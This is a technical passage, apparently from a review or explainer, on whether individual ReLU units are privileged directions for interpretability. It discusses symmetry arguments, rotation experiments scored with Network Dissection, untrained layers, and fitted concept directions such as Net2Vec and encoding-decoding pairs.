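The equation also fails for any other matrix that mixes units. If one of the new sums is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with both weights nonzero, then some positive x₁ and some x₂ make the sum negative. ReLU then outputs zero, and a small change in x₁ has no effect. On the other side of the equation, the same change still affects the result, because ReLU(x₁) doesn't depend on x₂. The two sides can agree only if each new sum uses a single old unit, so the matrix can only reorder and rescale units.

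### Theorem 3.3

Theorem 3.3 restates this result in terms of directions. Each unit's axis has a positive half, such as all the points with some fur and no wheel. An invertible matrix belongs to ReLU's intertwiner group exactly when it maps the set of these half-axes onto itself. Conversely, if every matrix in the group maps some finite set of directions onto itself, then each of those directions lies along a single unit's axis, on its positive or negative side.

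The direction (1, 1), which mixes two units, shows why the converse holds. Rescaling the second unit by 2, 3, 4 and so on turns this direction into (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4) and so on. These directions are all different, so no finite set can contain them all.

So the unit axes are the only finite set of directions that ReLU singles out. This depends on being able to rescale the units. Sigmoid and GELU units allow only reordering, which also maps the set of directions (1, 2) and (2, 1) onto itself, though neither lies on an axis. For the comparison with rotated layers, it matters more that applying a random rotation before any of these functions gives a different result from applying it after.

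The theorem is about architecture, so it holds for both trained networks and networks with random weights. It also doesn't involve concepts. Godfrey and colleagues call the theorem elementary and say only that it could justify interpreting single units. They add that it doesn't account for regularisation, such as weight decay, or any bias that the training algorithm itself introduces.

### Almost linear activation functions

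The intertwiner group doesn't measure how strongly an activation function favours the unit axes. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.99 hardly changes its input, yet it has the same group as ReLU. The group expands to include every invertible matrix only when the slope is exactly 1.

In the fur and wheel example, with a slope s for negative values, the two sides of the equation at (3, 1) differ by 0.71(1 − s), which shrinks steadily as s approaches 1. Godfrey and colleagues trained versions of ResNet20, a small residual network, with different slopes on CIFAR-10 photographs.

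| Slope for negative values | Mismatch at (3, 1) | Accuracy of ResNet20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.71 | 89.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 89.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 86.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 73.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 41.8% |

The accuracy declines gradually as the slope rises, and it is reasonable to expect the units' advantage over random directions to do the same. Dissecting these networks and rotating their layers would be a good test, because the slope could be adjusted gradually. Godfrey and colleagues used the networks for a different purpose and don't report Network Dissection scores for them. The drop in accuracy would complicate the test at high slopes, but between 0.1 and 0.5 the mismatch nearly halves while the accuracy changes by less than three points.

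### What to expect from a layer without an activation function

The symmetry argument makes a more specific prediction than the absence of a drop. Suppose two successive layers with weights W₁ and W₂ have no activation function between them. A network that starts training from W₁ and W₂ computes the same function as one that starts from QW₁ and W₂Qᵀ, where Q is a rotation. Each step of ordinary gradient descent changes both networks' weights in exactly the same way, apart from the rotation, so after training they still give the same output for every image and their hidden layers still differ by Q.

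Normally distributed starting weights make both starts equally likely, so training is equally likely to leave the layer in any orientation. Single units are then no better or worse than random mixtures of units, and the number of detectors should on average stay the same as α increases from 0 to 1.

### ResNet-50 with and without the last ReLU

To test their theory on large networks, Godfrey and colleagues used residual networks, which consist of blocks. Each block receives a list of activations x, computes a correction g(x), and adds the two. A standard ResNet-50 then applies ReLU to this sum, the block's residual output. Godfrey and colleagues built a modified ResNet-50 that omits this last ReLU but keeps the ones inside the blocks.

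Removing the activation function after the addition makes rotation possible because rotation distributes over addition: Qx + Qg(x) = Q(x + g(x)), where Q is the rotation matrix, x is the block's input and g(x) is the correction the block adds to it. All the residual outputs in a stack of modified blocks can then be rotated by the same Q, provided that each block first undoes Q when it computes its correction. An appendix to the paper shows that the matrix has to be the same for every block in the stack, because otherwise it can't be factored out of the sum.

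The third network was a version of ConvNeXt comparable to ResNet-50. ConvNeXt is a newer type of convolutional network, and it doesn't have an activation function on its residual outputs either.

All three networks had been trained to classify ImageNet images. Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified ResNet-50 for 88 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, and it reached 76.1 percent accuracy, about the usual figure for a ResNet-50. For the other two, they used weights that others had published. They followed the procedure of the AlexNet experiment, including the partial rotations, but their main measure was the share of units that qualify as detectors, whereas Bau and colleagues had counted unique detectors. Godfrey and colleagues plot the results as curves and describe the trends in the text, but do not give the counts.

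| Network and layer | Activation function on this output | Share of detectors as the rotation increases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, residual output | ReLU | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50, residual output | None | Stays constant |
| ConvNeXt, residual output | None | Rises |
| Modified ResNet-50, convolutional layer inside a block | Not stated | Rises |

Most detectors in the standard ResNet-50 and the ConvNeXt matched objects and scenes, so the two curves don't mainly reflect colours and textures, which even random filters can match.

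The drop in the standard ResNet-50's scores extends the AlexNet result to a much deeper architecture. The modified network's scores stay flat, as the symmetry argument predicts. Because the two ResNets differ in design by only one operation, comparing them provides the best evidence that the advantage of single units depends on the activation function.

#### Fewer detectors to lose

The two networks without ReLU on their residual outputs have far fewer detectors than the standard ResNet-50, even before any rotation. If only a few units count as detectors before rotation, the number cannot fall much, and a flat curve might only mean that it started near its minimum.

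However, the theory also predicts a low starting count. If the modified network's units are no better aligned with concepts than random mixtures are, they should score about as badly as random mixtures both before and after the rotation. The low start and the level curve would then have the same cause. The objection also can't account for the rise in the ConvNeXt's share of detectors, since a low starting count can only hide a fall.

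The modified network may also start with few detectors because it represents fewer of Broden's concepts in any direction. One could check this by comparing its starting count with that of the standard ResNet-50 after a full rotation. The two counts should be similar if removing ReLU destroys only the alignment, but if the rotated standard network still has many more detectors, the modified network has lost concepts as well. Godfrey and colleagues don't discuss this comparison.

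The modified network was also trained with label smoothing and a cyclic learning rate, while the standard network's published weights may come from a different training recipe. Such choices can greatly affect the number of detectors, since AlexNets with nearly equal accuracy differed clearly in how many they had. Training a standard ResNet-50 for the same 88 epochs with the same settings would control for these differences.

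#### Why would the count rise?

The rises, which Godfrey and colleagues call interesting and surprising, are hard to reconcile with the theory, because random mixtures can't score systematically higher than units in a layer where all orientations are equally likely. Something must make the unit axes of these layers score lower than other directions.

The measure may be part of the answer, because the share of units that pass can rise while the number of distinct concepts stays the same or falls. Suppose a layer has 2,048 independent units, and one of them, a sky detector, has 50 times the standard deviation of each of the others. The sky detector then supplies about 55 percent of the variance of a typical rotated unit. About half of the rotated units have a positive weight on it, and many of those could pass as sky detectors, where only one unit did before. An appendix to the paper plots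 distinct concepts by category, but the text doesn't describe a trend.

ConvNeXt networks are usually trained with a variant of Adam, the optimizer that may cause the extreme coordinates in language models, so the ConvNeXt could have a few units with similarly extreme values. This is a guess, and it can't explain the rise inside the modified ResNet-50, which was trained without Adam.

Whether the rise inside a block counts against the theory depends on which layer was measured. The modified network keeps the ReLUs inside its blocks. If the layer feeds into one of them, its units should be special under the theory, and a rise would count against the theory. If it is the last convolution in the block, its output goes straight into the sum with no ReLU applied. Godfrey and colleagues refer only to "the convolutional layer inside the residual block", so the result can't count for or against the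 theory until someone identifies the layer.

### A rotation before ReLU

Researchers can also test whether the unit axes matter by rotating them and checking whether the rest of the network can compensate, which requires no labelled concepts. The result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after ReLU.

The next layer can undo a rotation applied after ReLU, which is why the AlexNet with a rotated pool5 performed almost as well after retraining. If the rotation Q is applied before ReLU (σ), the next layer receives σ(Qx) instead of σ(x), and no choice of weights can correct for this on every image.

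In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Godfrey and colleagues, a rotation before ReLU reduced accuracy considerably more than reordering and rescaling the units. The comparison was well chosen because reordering and positive rescaling pass through ReLU, so some set of weights in the next layer can undo them exactly. Any accuracy lost in that condition is therefore due to imperfect retraining, and the extra loss with a rotation is due to mixing the units. Godfrey and colleagues left out the five-layer network's usual batch normalisation to match the theory closely. They also retrained the later layers with the original training settings, which makes it less likely that the rotated network merely had too little opportunity to adapt.

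ReLU discards information in an unrotated layer too, since it sets every negative sum to zero. But training can adjust the weights so that later layers don't depend on what ReLU discards. A rotation changes which values are negative, so ReLU then removes information that the later layers do depend on.

#### Retraining after each rotation

Brown and colleagues made the test harder by rotating one layer after another. They trained a network with the same basic architecture to 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, then multiplied the first layer's sums by a random orthogonal matrix before ReLU, froze that layer and retrained all the others. Next they rotated the second layer, froze the first two and retrained the rest, and so on through the network.

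Retraining couldn't invert the rotations. Accuracy fell significantly, and the error grew as Brown and colleagues moved to later layers. This growth is hard to interpret by itself, because each new rotation adds to the damage from earlier ones and leaves fewer layers to repair it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only one frozen layer at a time. The error again increased significantly, and more so for deeper layers.

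They also compared the rotated networks with networks whose first layers had random, untrained weights. Error increased by a similar amount in both. A trained layer in the wrong orientation seems to be about as useful to later layers as an untrained one, even though the rotated sums still contain everything the layer had extracted. The benefit of training a layer must then depend heavily on how its sums line up with the units on which ReLU acts.

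The similarity between the errors is more informative for the later layers, where rotation and random weights both do real damage, than for the first few. The first few layers resisted rotation relatively well, and Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which random features could replace the early layers of a vision network without a significant loss. If neither change does much harm there, we would expect similar errors.

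The two papers share an author, Davis Brown, and both experiments use small networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The test is worth repeating on a larger network, where later layers might have enough spare units to compensate for a rotation.

Brown and colleagues conclude that the directions of individual neurons are significant and that an arbitrary basis can't replace them. That seems right about what the network needs to classify images, but it doesn't imply that the neurons stand for concepts. The network may need a unit because its threshold separates one useful mixture of shapes and colours from another, and such a unit could have an IoU below 0.04 with every concept in Broden. Neither CIFAR-10 experiment scored units with Network Dissection.

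### Batch normalisation

Bau and colleagues suspect that the AlexNet with batch normalisation had fewer unique detectors because batch normalisation lets a network rotate its axes easily during training.

The symmetry argument suggests that batch normalisation does not make it possible to rotate the units. Godfrey and colleagues work out in an appendix what freedom it adds to a ReLU network. Batch normalisation divides each unit's sum by its standard deviation, so tripling the sum doesn't change the result. Each unit can therefore be rescaled without affecting the output, but the units still can't be rotated. A rotation would change the sums from which the network computes averages and standard deviations, and ReLU would still act on the mixed values afterwards. Batch normalisation treats the units one by one, as ReLU does, so if it affects which directions the network uses, it favours the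 unit axes.

Rotating the batch-normalised AlexNet would test the explanation. If batch normalisation had already left conv5 in an arbitrary orientation, a random rotation would only produce another arbitrary orientation and on average make no difference. Bau and colleagues don't report this test. But ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation throughout, and its share of detectors falls when Godfrey and colleagues rotate it. Its units must have been better aligned with concepts than random mixtures are, so batch normalisation doesn't by itself put a layer in an arbitrary orientation.

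ResNet-152 also uses batch normalisation, and it had more unique detectors than the VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet networks in the 2017 comparison. A network with batch normalisation can therefore have many detectors. But ResNet-152 is far deeper than the others and has many more units in its last convolutional layer than VGG-16 or AlexNet, so the comparison can't rule out that batch normalisation reduced its number of detectors.

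The lower count in AlexNet is still unexplained. Bau and colleagues describe only one network with batch normalisation, but their three repeats with different starting weights all had similar counts, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Batch normalisation may make units less selective. It subtracts each unit's average before ReLU, so roughly half of the unit's sums are positive and the unit is active for a wide range of images, unless the offset the network then learns counteracts this. Measuring how often the conv5 units are active in AlexNets with and without batch normalisation would be an easy first check.

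## Rotating an untrained layer

Combining the two comparisons gives four layers to score. For AlexNet's conv5, researchers have published results for only the top row of this table.

| | Original units | Rotated units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | About 60 concepts | About 12 concepts |
| Untrained | Perhaps 10 concepts | Unknown |

(The figure of 10 comes from conv3 after nine training iterations, so it is only a stand-in for an untrained conv5.)

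From the top row alone, the original units' advantage over rotated units could come from training or from the architecture. If the trained network scores higher in the left column, that alone could mean either that its units align better with concepts or that the layer represents more of them. The right column comes closer to measuring how many concepts the layer represents, since rotated units have no special relation to the original axes. The network in the bottom row has learned nothing, so any average difference between its original and rotated units must come from the architecture.

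Even without an experiment, we know that rotation can't remove more concepts than a layer has. If an untrained conv5 covers 10 concepts, rotation can remove at most 10, whereas it removed about 48 from the trained layer. Most of the concepts that the trained layer lost are therefore ones its units did not match before training.

But the proportions could still be the same, and this would change the interpretation.

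| Hypothetical result | Untrained, original | Untrained, rotated | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drop | 10 | 10 | Units had no advantage before training |
| Same proportional drop as after training | 10 | 2 | The architecture already gave units a fivefold advantage, and training added concepts |
| Rise | 10 | 15 | Units started out worse than mixtures, and training reversed this |

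One network would be enough to distinguish a count of 10 concepts from a count of 2. Detecting smaller differences would take more networks, because a count that averages 10 can easily vary by 3 from one set of random weights to the next. With 20 untrained networks, the standard error of the average difference would be about one concept.

### Before the activation function

For some untrained layers, the effect of rotation before the activation function can be worked out exactly. Let h be the list of values that a filter receives at one position, and W the matrix of the layer's weights, with one row per unit. The layer's weighted sums are

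z = Wh + b

where b is the list of biases, the constants that the units add to their sums. Suppose that every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same standard deviation σ. Rotating the sums gives

Qz = (QW)h + Qb

The rotated layer is thus an ordinary layer with weights QW and biases Qb. Each column of W holds the weights that the 256 units give to one input. The probability density of a column w is proportional to

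exp(−‖w‖² / 2σ²)

and depends only on the column's length. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so Qw has the same distribution as w. The columns are independent of one another, and therefore QW as a whole has the same distribution as W.

The biases do not affect the masks because Network Dissection sets a separate threshold for each unit. A bias adds the same constant to the unit's activation at every position and to its threshold.

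Rotation therefore leaves the expected score unchanged, whether the score is the number of unique detectors, the share of units that pass or the average IoU. The same is true of partial rotations, because Q^α is also orthogonal. For any single network, the counts before and after rotation will usually differ somewhat by chance.

The argument assumes nothing about the earlier layers except that W was drawn independently of them, so they could even be trained. One could keep the first four layers of a trained AlexNet, draw new random weights for conv5 and rotate that layer. Before rotation, it would probably match more concepts than conv5 in a fully untrained network because its inputs are richer, so rotation could remove more matches if ReLU does favour units.

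#### Where the symmetry is only approximate

AlexNet's conv5 doesn't quite meet the conditions. Its units form two groups of 128, each receiving only half of the maps from conv4, so W contains two blocks of zeros. A full rotation fills these in, so every rotated unit draws on all the conv4 maps and QW can't have the same distribution as W. The difference probably matters little in an untrained network, where neither half of conv4 has specialised in anything. Rotating each group separately would avoid the problem, because the argument then applies exactly within each group.

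Other ways of drawing the initial weights can also break the symmetry. If two weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and both come out as 1, a 45-degree turn changes the pair to (1.41, 0), which the original draw could never produce. However, a conv5 filter adds up 1,728 weighted values, and sums of so many independent terms are close to normally distributed whatever the distribution of the individual weights, so the scores should be nearly the same on average. Equal spread across units matters more, because units that start with much larger weights than others will dominate the rotated mixtures.

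### After ReLU

Network Dissection normally scores conv5 after ReLU. For the original units, scoring before ReLU gives almost the same result. If a unit's threshold is positive, the same positions exceed it before and after ReLU, which changes only negative activations. The enlarged mask changes slightly because ReLU replaces negative values next to the active region with zeros.

For rotated units it can make a difference, because they mix the values that ReLU leaves behind, including all the zeros.

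| Version of the untrained layer | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| Original units, before ReLU | Some value s |
| Rotated units, before ReLU | Exactly s |
| Original units, after ReLU | Almost s, if the thresholds are positive |
| Rotated units, after ReLU | Not determined by the symmetry |

A rough prediction for the last row is still possible, because the entries of Q behave almost like independent normal draws. Rotating the output of ReLU is therefore nearly the same as adding one more untrained layer whose filters each cover a single position. The formula for deep random layers then gives the correlation between a random filter's responses to two patches that have nothing in common. In the first layer, this correlation is 0 for original units and about 0.32 for rotated ones. In conv5, after four earlier ReLU layers, it is 0.68 for original units and only slightly higher, 0.74, for rotated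 ones.

A higher correlation means the units differ less in what they respond to, which should reduce the number of unique detectors. The effect could be noticeable in conv1 but should be small in conv5.

A second effect favours the rotated units. Some units in a deep random layer have negative sums for nearly every patch, so they are almost always silent after ReLU. If every pair of patches has a correlation of 0.68 and all patches are equally strong, about 4 percent of units, or 10 out of 256, are active at fewer than 0.5 percent of positions, which makes their threshold zero. Bau and colleagues' formula for the mask includes values equal to the threshold, so taken literally it marks every image in full for such a unit. The unit would pass as a detector for any concept that covers more than 4 percent of the pixels, such as a common colour. With a strict inequality, its mask would contain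 only the few places where it is active. Rotated units are rarely silent, so anyone running the test should check how the code handles ties.

Biases matter at this stage too. Large positive biases keep nearly all sums positive, so ReLU changes almost nothing and the exact result carries over, while large negative biases make most units output zero. Bau and colleagues describe their untrained AlexNet only as "random" and don't give its initial weights or biases.

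An untrained conv5 should lose few or no concepts under rotation. This prediction assumes wide layers without biases or normalisation, and it concerns typical responses, whereas the score depends on the top half percent of responses. It could well be off by a few concepts out of ten, but a drop of 80 percent would be surprising.

### No published test

No one appears to have published a Network Dissection of a rotated untrained network. Bau and colleagues rotated only trained layers, as did Zhou and colleagues. Godfrey and colleagues dissected and rotated three networks, with and without a final ReLU, but all three were trained.

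This gap is odd because the original project had both an AlexNet with random weights and code for rotating layers. Applying that code to the network would have produced the missing result.

### Klindt and colleagues' interpretability index

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence from an untrained vision network, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They wanted to know whether some directions in a layer are easier to interpret than its neurons, and needed a score that didn't require human raters or a list of concepts.

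Their interpretability index measures how similar a direction's top images are. For each image, they average each unit's activation map into a single number, so each image becomes a point in activation space. They then find the five images with the largest values along the direction and average the similarity over all pairs of these images. A direction whose top five images are all red cars scores higher than one whose top five mix cars and cats.

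The simplest of the three similarity measures compares the average colours of two images. The second, LPIPS, compares the activations that the images produce in another trained network, and is meant to approximate how similar they look to people. The third depends only on whether the images belong to the same class.

Klindt and colleagues checked the approach against human judgement using data from an earlier experiment. Participants had seen the images that activated a neuron most and least strongly, then guessed which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a rule that picks the new image most similar to one of the nine top images. When similarity was measured with LPIPS, the rule agreed moderately well with human choices in the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and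 1 is perfect agreement. Because agreement was better in early layers, they did most of their analysis on an early layer with 256 neurons, in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

#### Neurons against clusters

Klindt and colleagues found their directions with K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. They clustered the activations by angle and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. With 256 clusters for 256 neurons, the cluster directions had a higher index than the neurons. They also had a higher index than directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time. Varying the number of clusters between 128 and 512 made little difference.

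The researchers also split the neurons at the median interpretability index and clustered each half separately. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons in both halves, so the advantage wasn't limited to neurons that were hard to interpret. Moving from one cluster centre towards another lowered the index sharply.

The cluster directions also did better than neurons in the guessing task, where the rule predicted their responses more accurately. This held for colour, LPIPS and class, and also when the new images activated the direction less strongly. The gain was largest for colour and smallest for class. Klindt and colleagues found a similar advantage for clusters in brain recordings.

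#### The same task before training

In an appendix, Klindt and colleagues repeated the guessing task with an untrained version of the network and found the same kind of gap between neurons and clusters. Training changed which kind of similarity predicted the responses. In the untrained network, colour predicted the responses of both neurons and clusters well. Class became a better predictor after training.

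The shift is consistent with the early snapshots of AlexNet, in which units matched sky, grass and chequered patterns long before they matched cars. A random filter's weights don't relate a red car to a blue one, but training a network to classify CIFAR-10 images favours weights that do.

#### What the gap leaves open

The gap before training would be there whether or not an untrained network's units were special, so it isn't evidence about units and architecture. K-means fits its directions to the data. It groups images with similar activations, so the images at the centre of a group will tend to look alike, even if the network's weights are random. If the untrained layer were perfectly symmetric, with units exactly as good as random mixtures, the fitted directions would most likely beat both.

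A random rotation tests whether units score higher than random directions, which Klindt and colleagues didn't include. They could easily add them by scoring 256 rotated units alongside the 256 neurons and 256 clusters, before and after training. They wouldn't need to cluster the rotated layer separately, because rotation preserves angles and K-means would find the same clusters, apart from differences due to its random starting points. This would cover all four combinations of trained or untrained and rotated or unrotated, although with a different score.

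Like any inspection of top images, the interpretability index could also easily miss a drop that Network Dissection would register. Unlike Network Dissection, the index uses only five whole images, ignores where in the image the unit is active and needs no named concept. For example, five images of plain blue backgrounds could give a high index for colour, even if the unit misses most of the sky in a collection of street scenes.

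In another experiment, which comes closer to a rotation, Klindt and colleagues took every pair of neurons, brought the two activations to a common scale, added them and calculated the index of the sum. Each sum is a direction halfway between two units, like the 45-degree turn in the fur and wheel example. Most sums scored lower than the higher-scoring neuron in the pair, but a good fraction scored higher.

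This result is weaker evidence for the units than it seems, because the comparison favors them. If the two neurons and their sum were three equally good directions with unrelated scores, the sum would score highest only a third of the time. Comparing the sum's score with the average score of the two neurons would be fairer. The experiment also used the trained network, and the appendix on the untrained one covers only the guessing task.

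#### Neurons that are active alone

Klindt and colleagues also suggest why ReLU might make some neurons interpretable. With two neurons, there are four combinations of signs before ReLU. If both sums are positive, ReLU changes nothing, and if both are negative, it sets both to zero. In the other two cases, only one neuron stays active to represent the image. They predicted that neurons often active alone would be easier to interpret. Consistent with this, they found that neurons whose activity more closely followed the average of the others had a lower index.

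ReLU divides up activation space in this way even before training, so the mechanism could operate in an untrained network. Measuring the same correlation there could test whether it does. But the correlation compares some neurons with others and doesn't show that neurons as a group score higher than random mixtures of them.

### The four-cell design in language models

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full design in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, although they studied language models and scored them differently. They took pairs of models with the same architecture but different random starting weights, matched each unit in one model to the most strongly correlated unit in the other, and tested the match on new sentences. Then they rotated one model's activations and repeated the procedure. If units are no better than random mixtures,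 the rotation should not change the average correlation.

De Varda and colleagues compared the original units with rotated ones at 29 points during training, for models of five sizes. Before training, the original units had an average advantage of 0.003 in correlation (95 percent confidence interval −0.001 to 0.007). By the end of training, the advantage was 0.014 (0.010 to 0.018). It grew in all five sizes, mostly late in training. They conclude that any contribution from the architecture is small and that most of the advantage is learned.

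The measurements were taken in the residual stream, which has no activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. If its starting weights are normally distributed, then by the symmetry argument there should be almost no advantage before training, and the first measurement is consistent with this. AlexNet's conv5 does have a ReLU, so the result doesn't show how an untrained conv5 would respond to rotation.

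## Learned directions and units shared between networks

Random rotations can show that units match more concepts than arbitrary directions do, but testing whether units are the best basis requires deliberately fitted directions. Klindt and colleagues fitted cluster centres that scored higher than neurons on their interpretability index, but the index does not measure where in an image a direction is active.

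Network Dissection doesn't have this limitation, and it can score a fitted direction in the same way as a rotated unit.

### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used Broden's labels to fit a separate set of weights for each concept. They applied a threshold to each AlexNet unit, letting through its top 0.5 percent of activations, and took a weighted sum of what remained. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights until the sum marked the concept's pixels as well as it could. (Strictly speaking, the result isn't a direction in activation space, because each unit passes through its own threshold before entering the sum.)

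In conv5, the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7 percent of the concepts. For colours, it scored up to four times as high. This fits the idea that late layers seldom have a unit dedicated to a single colour, though colours also had the most room to improve.

A combination can copy a single unit by giving every other unit a weight of zero, so the failures on the remaining quarter of the concepts must come from the fitting. The *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* attribute most of them to concepts that have very few training examples or that fill only about 1 percent of an image, which is hard to work with on a 13 × 13 map. For some other concepts, the combination raised IoU by as much as 0.4.

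Concepts differ in how many units they need. Results for airplanes and sofas kept improving as Fong and Vedaldi added units, while results for birds and cows were best with a few units and then got slightly worse, probably because the extra weights overfitted. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses Net2Vec as a baseline and limits one version of it to 16 units per concept, the number Fong and Vedaldi recommended for objects.

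A fitted combination of units can respond to trains more selectively than the best single unit. The unit with the best score for trains, unit 96 in conv5, had no train among its 26 most activating images. Most of the top images for the combination showed trains or objects that looked like them, including buses and a washing machine.

These scores can't be compared with Network Dissection's, because *Net2Vec* computes the IoU only over images that contain the concept, so false positives in other images don't lower it. One conv1 unit has an IoU of 0.25 for aquariums and 0.21 for swimming pools, but only 0.02 for water. It presumably detects a certain blue, and its scores would be much lower if they took into account every blue thing in Broden. The comparison between units and combinations is still fair in this respect, since both are scored the same way.

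### More concepts than units

Fong and Vedaldi fitted weights for 682 concepts in a layer of 256 units, or about 2.7 concepts per unit. If the layer represents all of them, it represents more concepts than it has units, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition, and some concepts have to share units.

Suppose a layer has three units, A, B and C, and represents four concepts. Sky activates A alone. Fur activates A and B equally, wheels activate B and C, and grass activates A and C. Each concept has the same total strength, and only one is present at a time.

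| Direction | Sky | Fur | Wheel | Grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit A | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Unit C | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (A + B) / √2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (B + C) / √2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (A + C) / √2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.9, unit A detects sky, but units B and C can't detect anything because each responds equally to two concepts. The three fitted directions detect fur, wheels and grass, so they cover three concepts, while the three units cover only one.

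Sharing units can produce false detections. If fur and a wheel appear at the same position, their activations add up to (0.71, 1.41, 0.71), and the value along the grass direction is 1, as it would be if grass were there. Sharing therefore works only if such concepts rarely appear at the same position.

In a layer this small, a random direction may be close to a useful one by chance. With 256 units it almost never is, which is why units can score higher than random directions but lower than fitted ones. The lamp model from the rotation test gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose a concept covers 0.5 percent of the pixels and shifts the layer's activations by a total of four standard deviations, spread equally over some number of units.

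| Units that share the concept | IoU of the best unit | IoU of the best of 256 random directions | IoU of the ideal fitted direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

When four or nine units share the concept, a single unit still passes the threshold of 0.04 and every random direction fails, so rotation removes the concept from the count, even though the unit captures only a small part of what the layer contains. The count can therefore drop by 80 percent under rotation even if units are a poor basis. The model overstates how well the fitted direction performs, because it leaves out interference from other concepts and assumes perfect fitting.

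### Encoding-decoding direction pairs

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn a set of direction pairs without using concept labels, with one pair for each presumed concept. Activations move along the encoding direction as the concept becomes stronger, and the decoding direction is the set of weights used to recover the concept's strength from the activations.

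A concept's encoding and decoding directions can differ when concepts overlap. If fur activates the first of two units and grass activates both equally, fur's encoding direction is (1, 0). The first unit responds to both concepts, but the decoding direction (1, −1) gives 1 for fur and 0 for grass. Network Dissection scores decoding directions because they act as detectors.

Each detector computes

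y = σ(w · x − b)

where w is the decoding direction, x is the list of activations at one position, b is a learned threshold and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting adjusts all the detectors together so that each position activates only a few of them, outputs lie close to 0 or 1, and no detector responds to almost everything or almost nothing.

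The method also uses the network's later layers to choose directions. It shifts an image's activations towards the point where every detector is at its decision boundary, and favours directions for which this shift makes the network's classification as uncertain as possible. This assumes that a network with no clear evidence about any concept shouldn't be confident about the class.

Doumanoglou and colleagues applied this to the last convolutional layer of five networks and labelled the resulting directions with Network Dissection. Their baselines were each network's own units and two standard ways of splitting a table of activations into components, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation. Non-negative matrix factorisation returns the units themselves when it has as many components as the layer has units.

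For a ResNet18 trained on Places365, with 512 directions in each set, the detectors above the threshold of 0.04 were as follows.

| Category | Units: detectors | Units: concepts | Learned: detectors | Learned: concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | 269 | 135 | 236 | 165 |
| Object | 107 | 43 | 128 | 66 |
| Texture | 26 | 17 | 27 | 22 |
| Part | 11 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Material | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
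| Colour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 414 | 204 | 407 | 269 |

The learned directions cover 32 percent more concepts than the units, although slightly fewer of them qualify as detectors. Most of the gain comes from fewer duplicates, about 1.5 detectors per concept instead of 2. The fitting partly encourages this, because its sparsity goal is harder to reach when detectors respond to the same positions.

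#### Is the comparison fair?

There are as many learned directions as units, 512 of each. A learned set of only 448 directions still covers more concepts (223) than the 512 units do. With 384 directions, coverage falls to 194 concepts.

The thresholds are less fair to individual units. Each unit's mask contains its top 0.5 percent of activations, whereas the learned detectors' thresholds are also learned. For ResNet18, Doumanoglou and colleagues limit each detector to between about 400 and 50,000 positions. If the network's maps have the usual 7 × 7 positions, Broden provides some three million, so a learned mask can cover roughly 0.01 to 1.6 percent of them, depending on its concept. For a concept that covers 1.6 percent of the pixels, a unit's IoU can't exceed about 0.31, but a learned detector's could in principle reach 1.

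The learned directions also had the advantage of being fitted, without labels, to images from Broden, the test collection. The units came from training on Places365 and were not fitted to Broden.

Average precision avoids the need to choose a threshold, because it summarises how well a detector ranks positions over all thresholds. Doumanoglou and colleagues also report a score for variety, which amounts to the sum of the best IoU for each detected concept. They choose each label on one part of Broden and measure its IoU on another, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend.

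| Network | Directions | Average precision, units | Average precision, learned | Summed IoU, units | Summed IoU, learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 18.7 | 37.0 |
| EfficientNet | 1,280 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 7.1 | 19.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 14.3 | 31.2 |
| VGG16 | 512 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 16.6 | 36.0 |

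In ResNet18, the learned directions nearly double the summed IoU but raise average precision by only 0.04. Much of their apparent advantage may therefore come from the thresholds and from having fewer duplicates, rather than from better directions. Giving each unit a learned threshold too would show how much of the advantage comes from the thresholds. The learned directions still score higher on both measures in all five networks, though the difference in VGG16 may be too small to be meaningful.

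The directions in these sets needn't be perpendicular, so the sets aren't rotations of the unit basis. Doumanoglou and colleagues also fitted perpendicular sets for ResNet18, EfficientNet and ResNet50, after bringing the units to a common scale. All three sets scored higher than the units on both measures, even with an eighth fewer directions. In ResNet18, for example, 448 perpendicular directions had a summed IoU of 26.4, against 18.7 for the 512 units. This is direct evidence against the claim that units are the best axes, although the learned thresholds also contribute to the higher scores.

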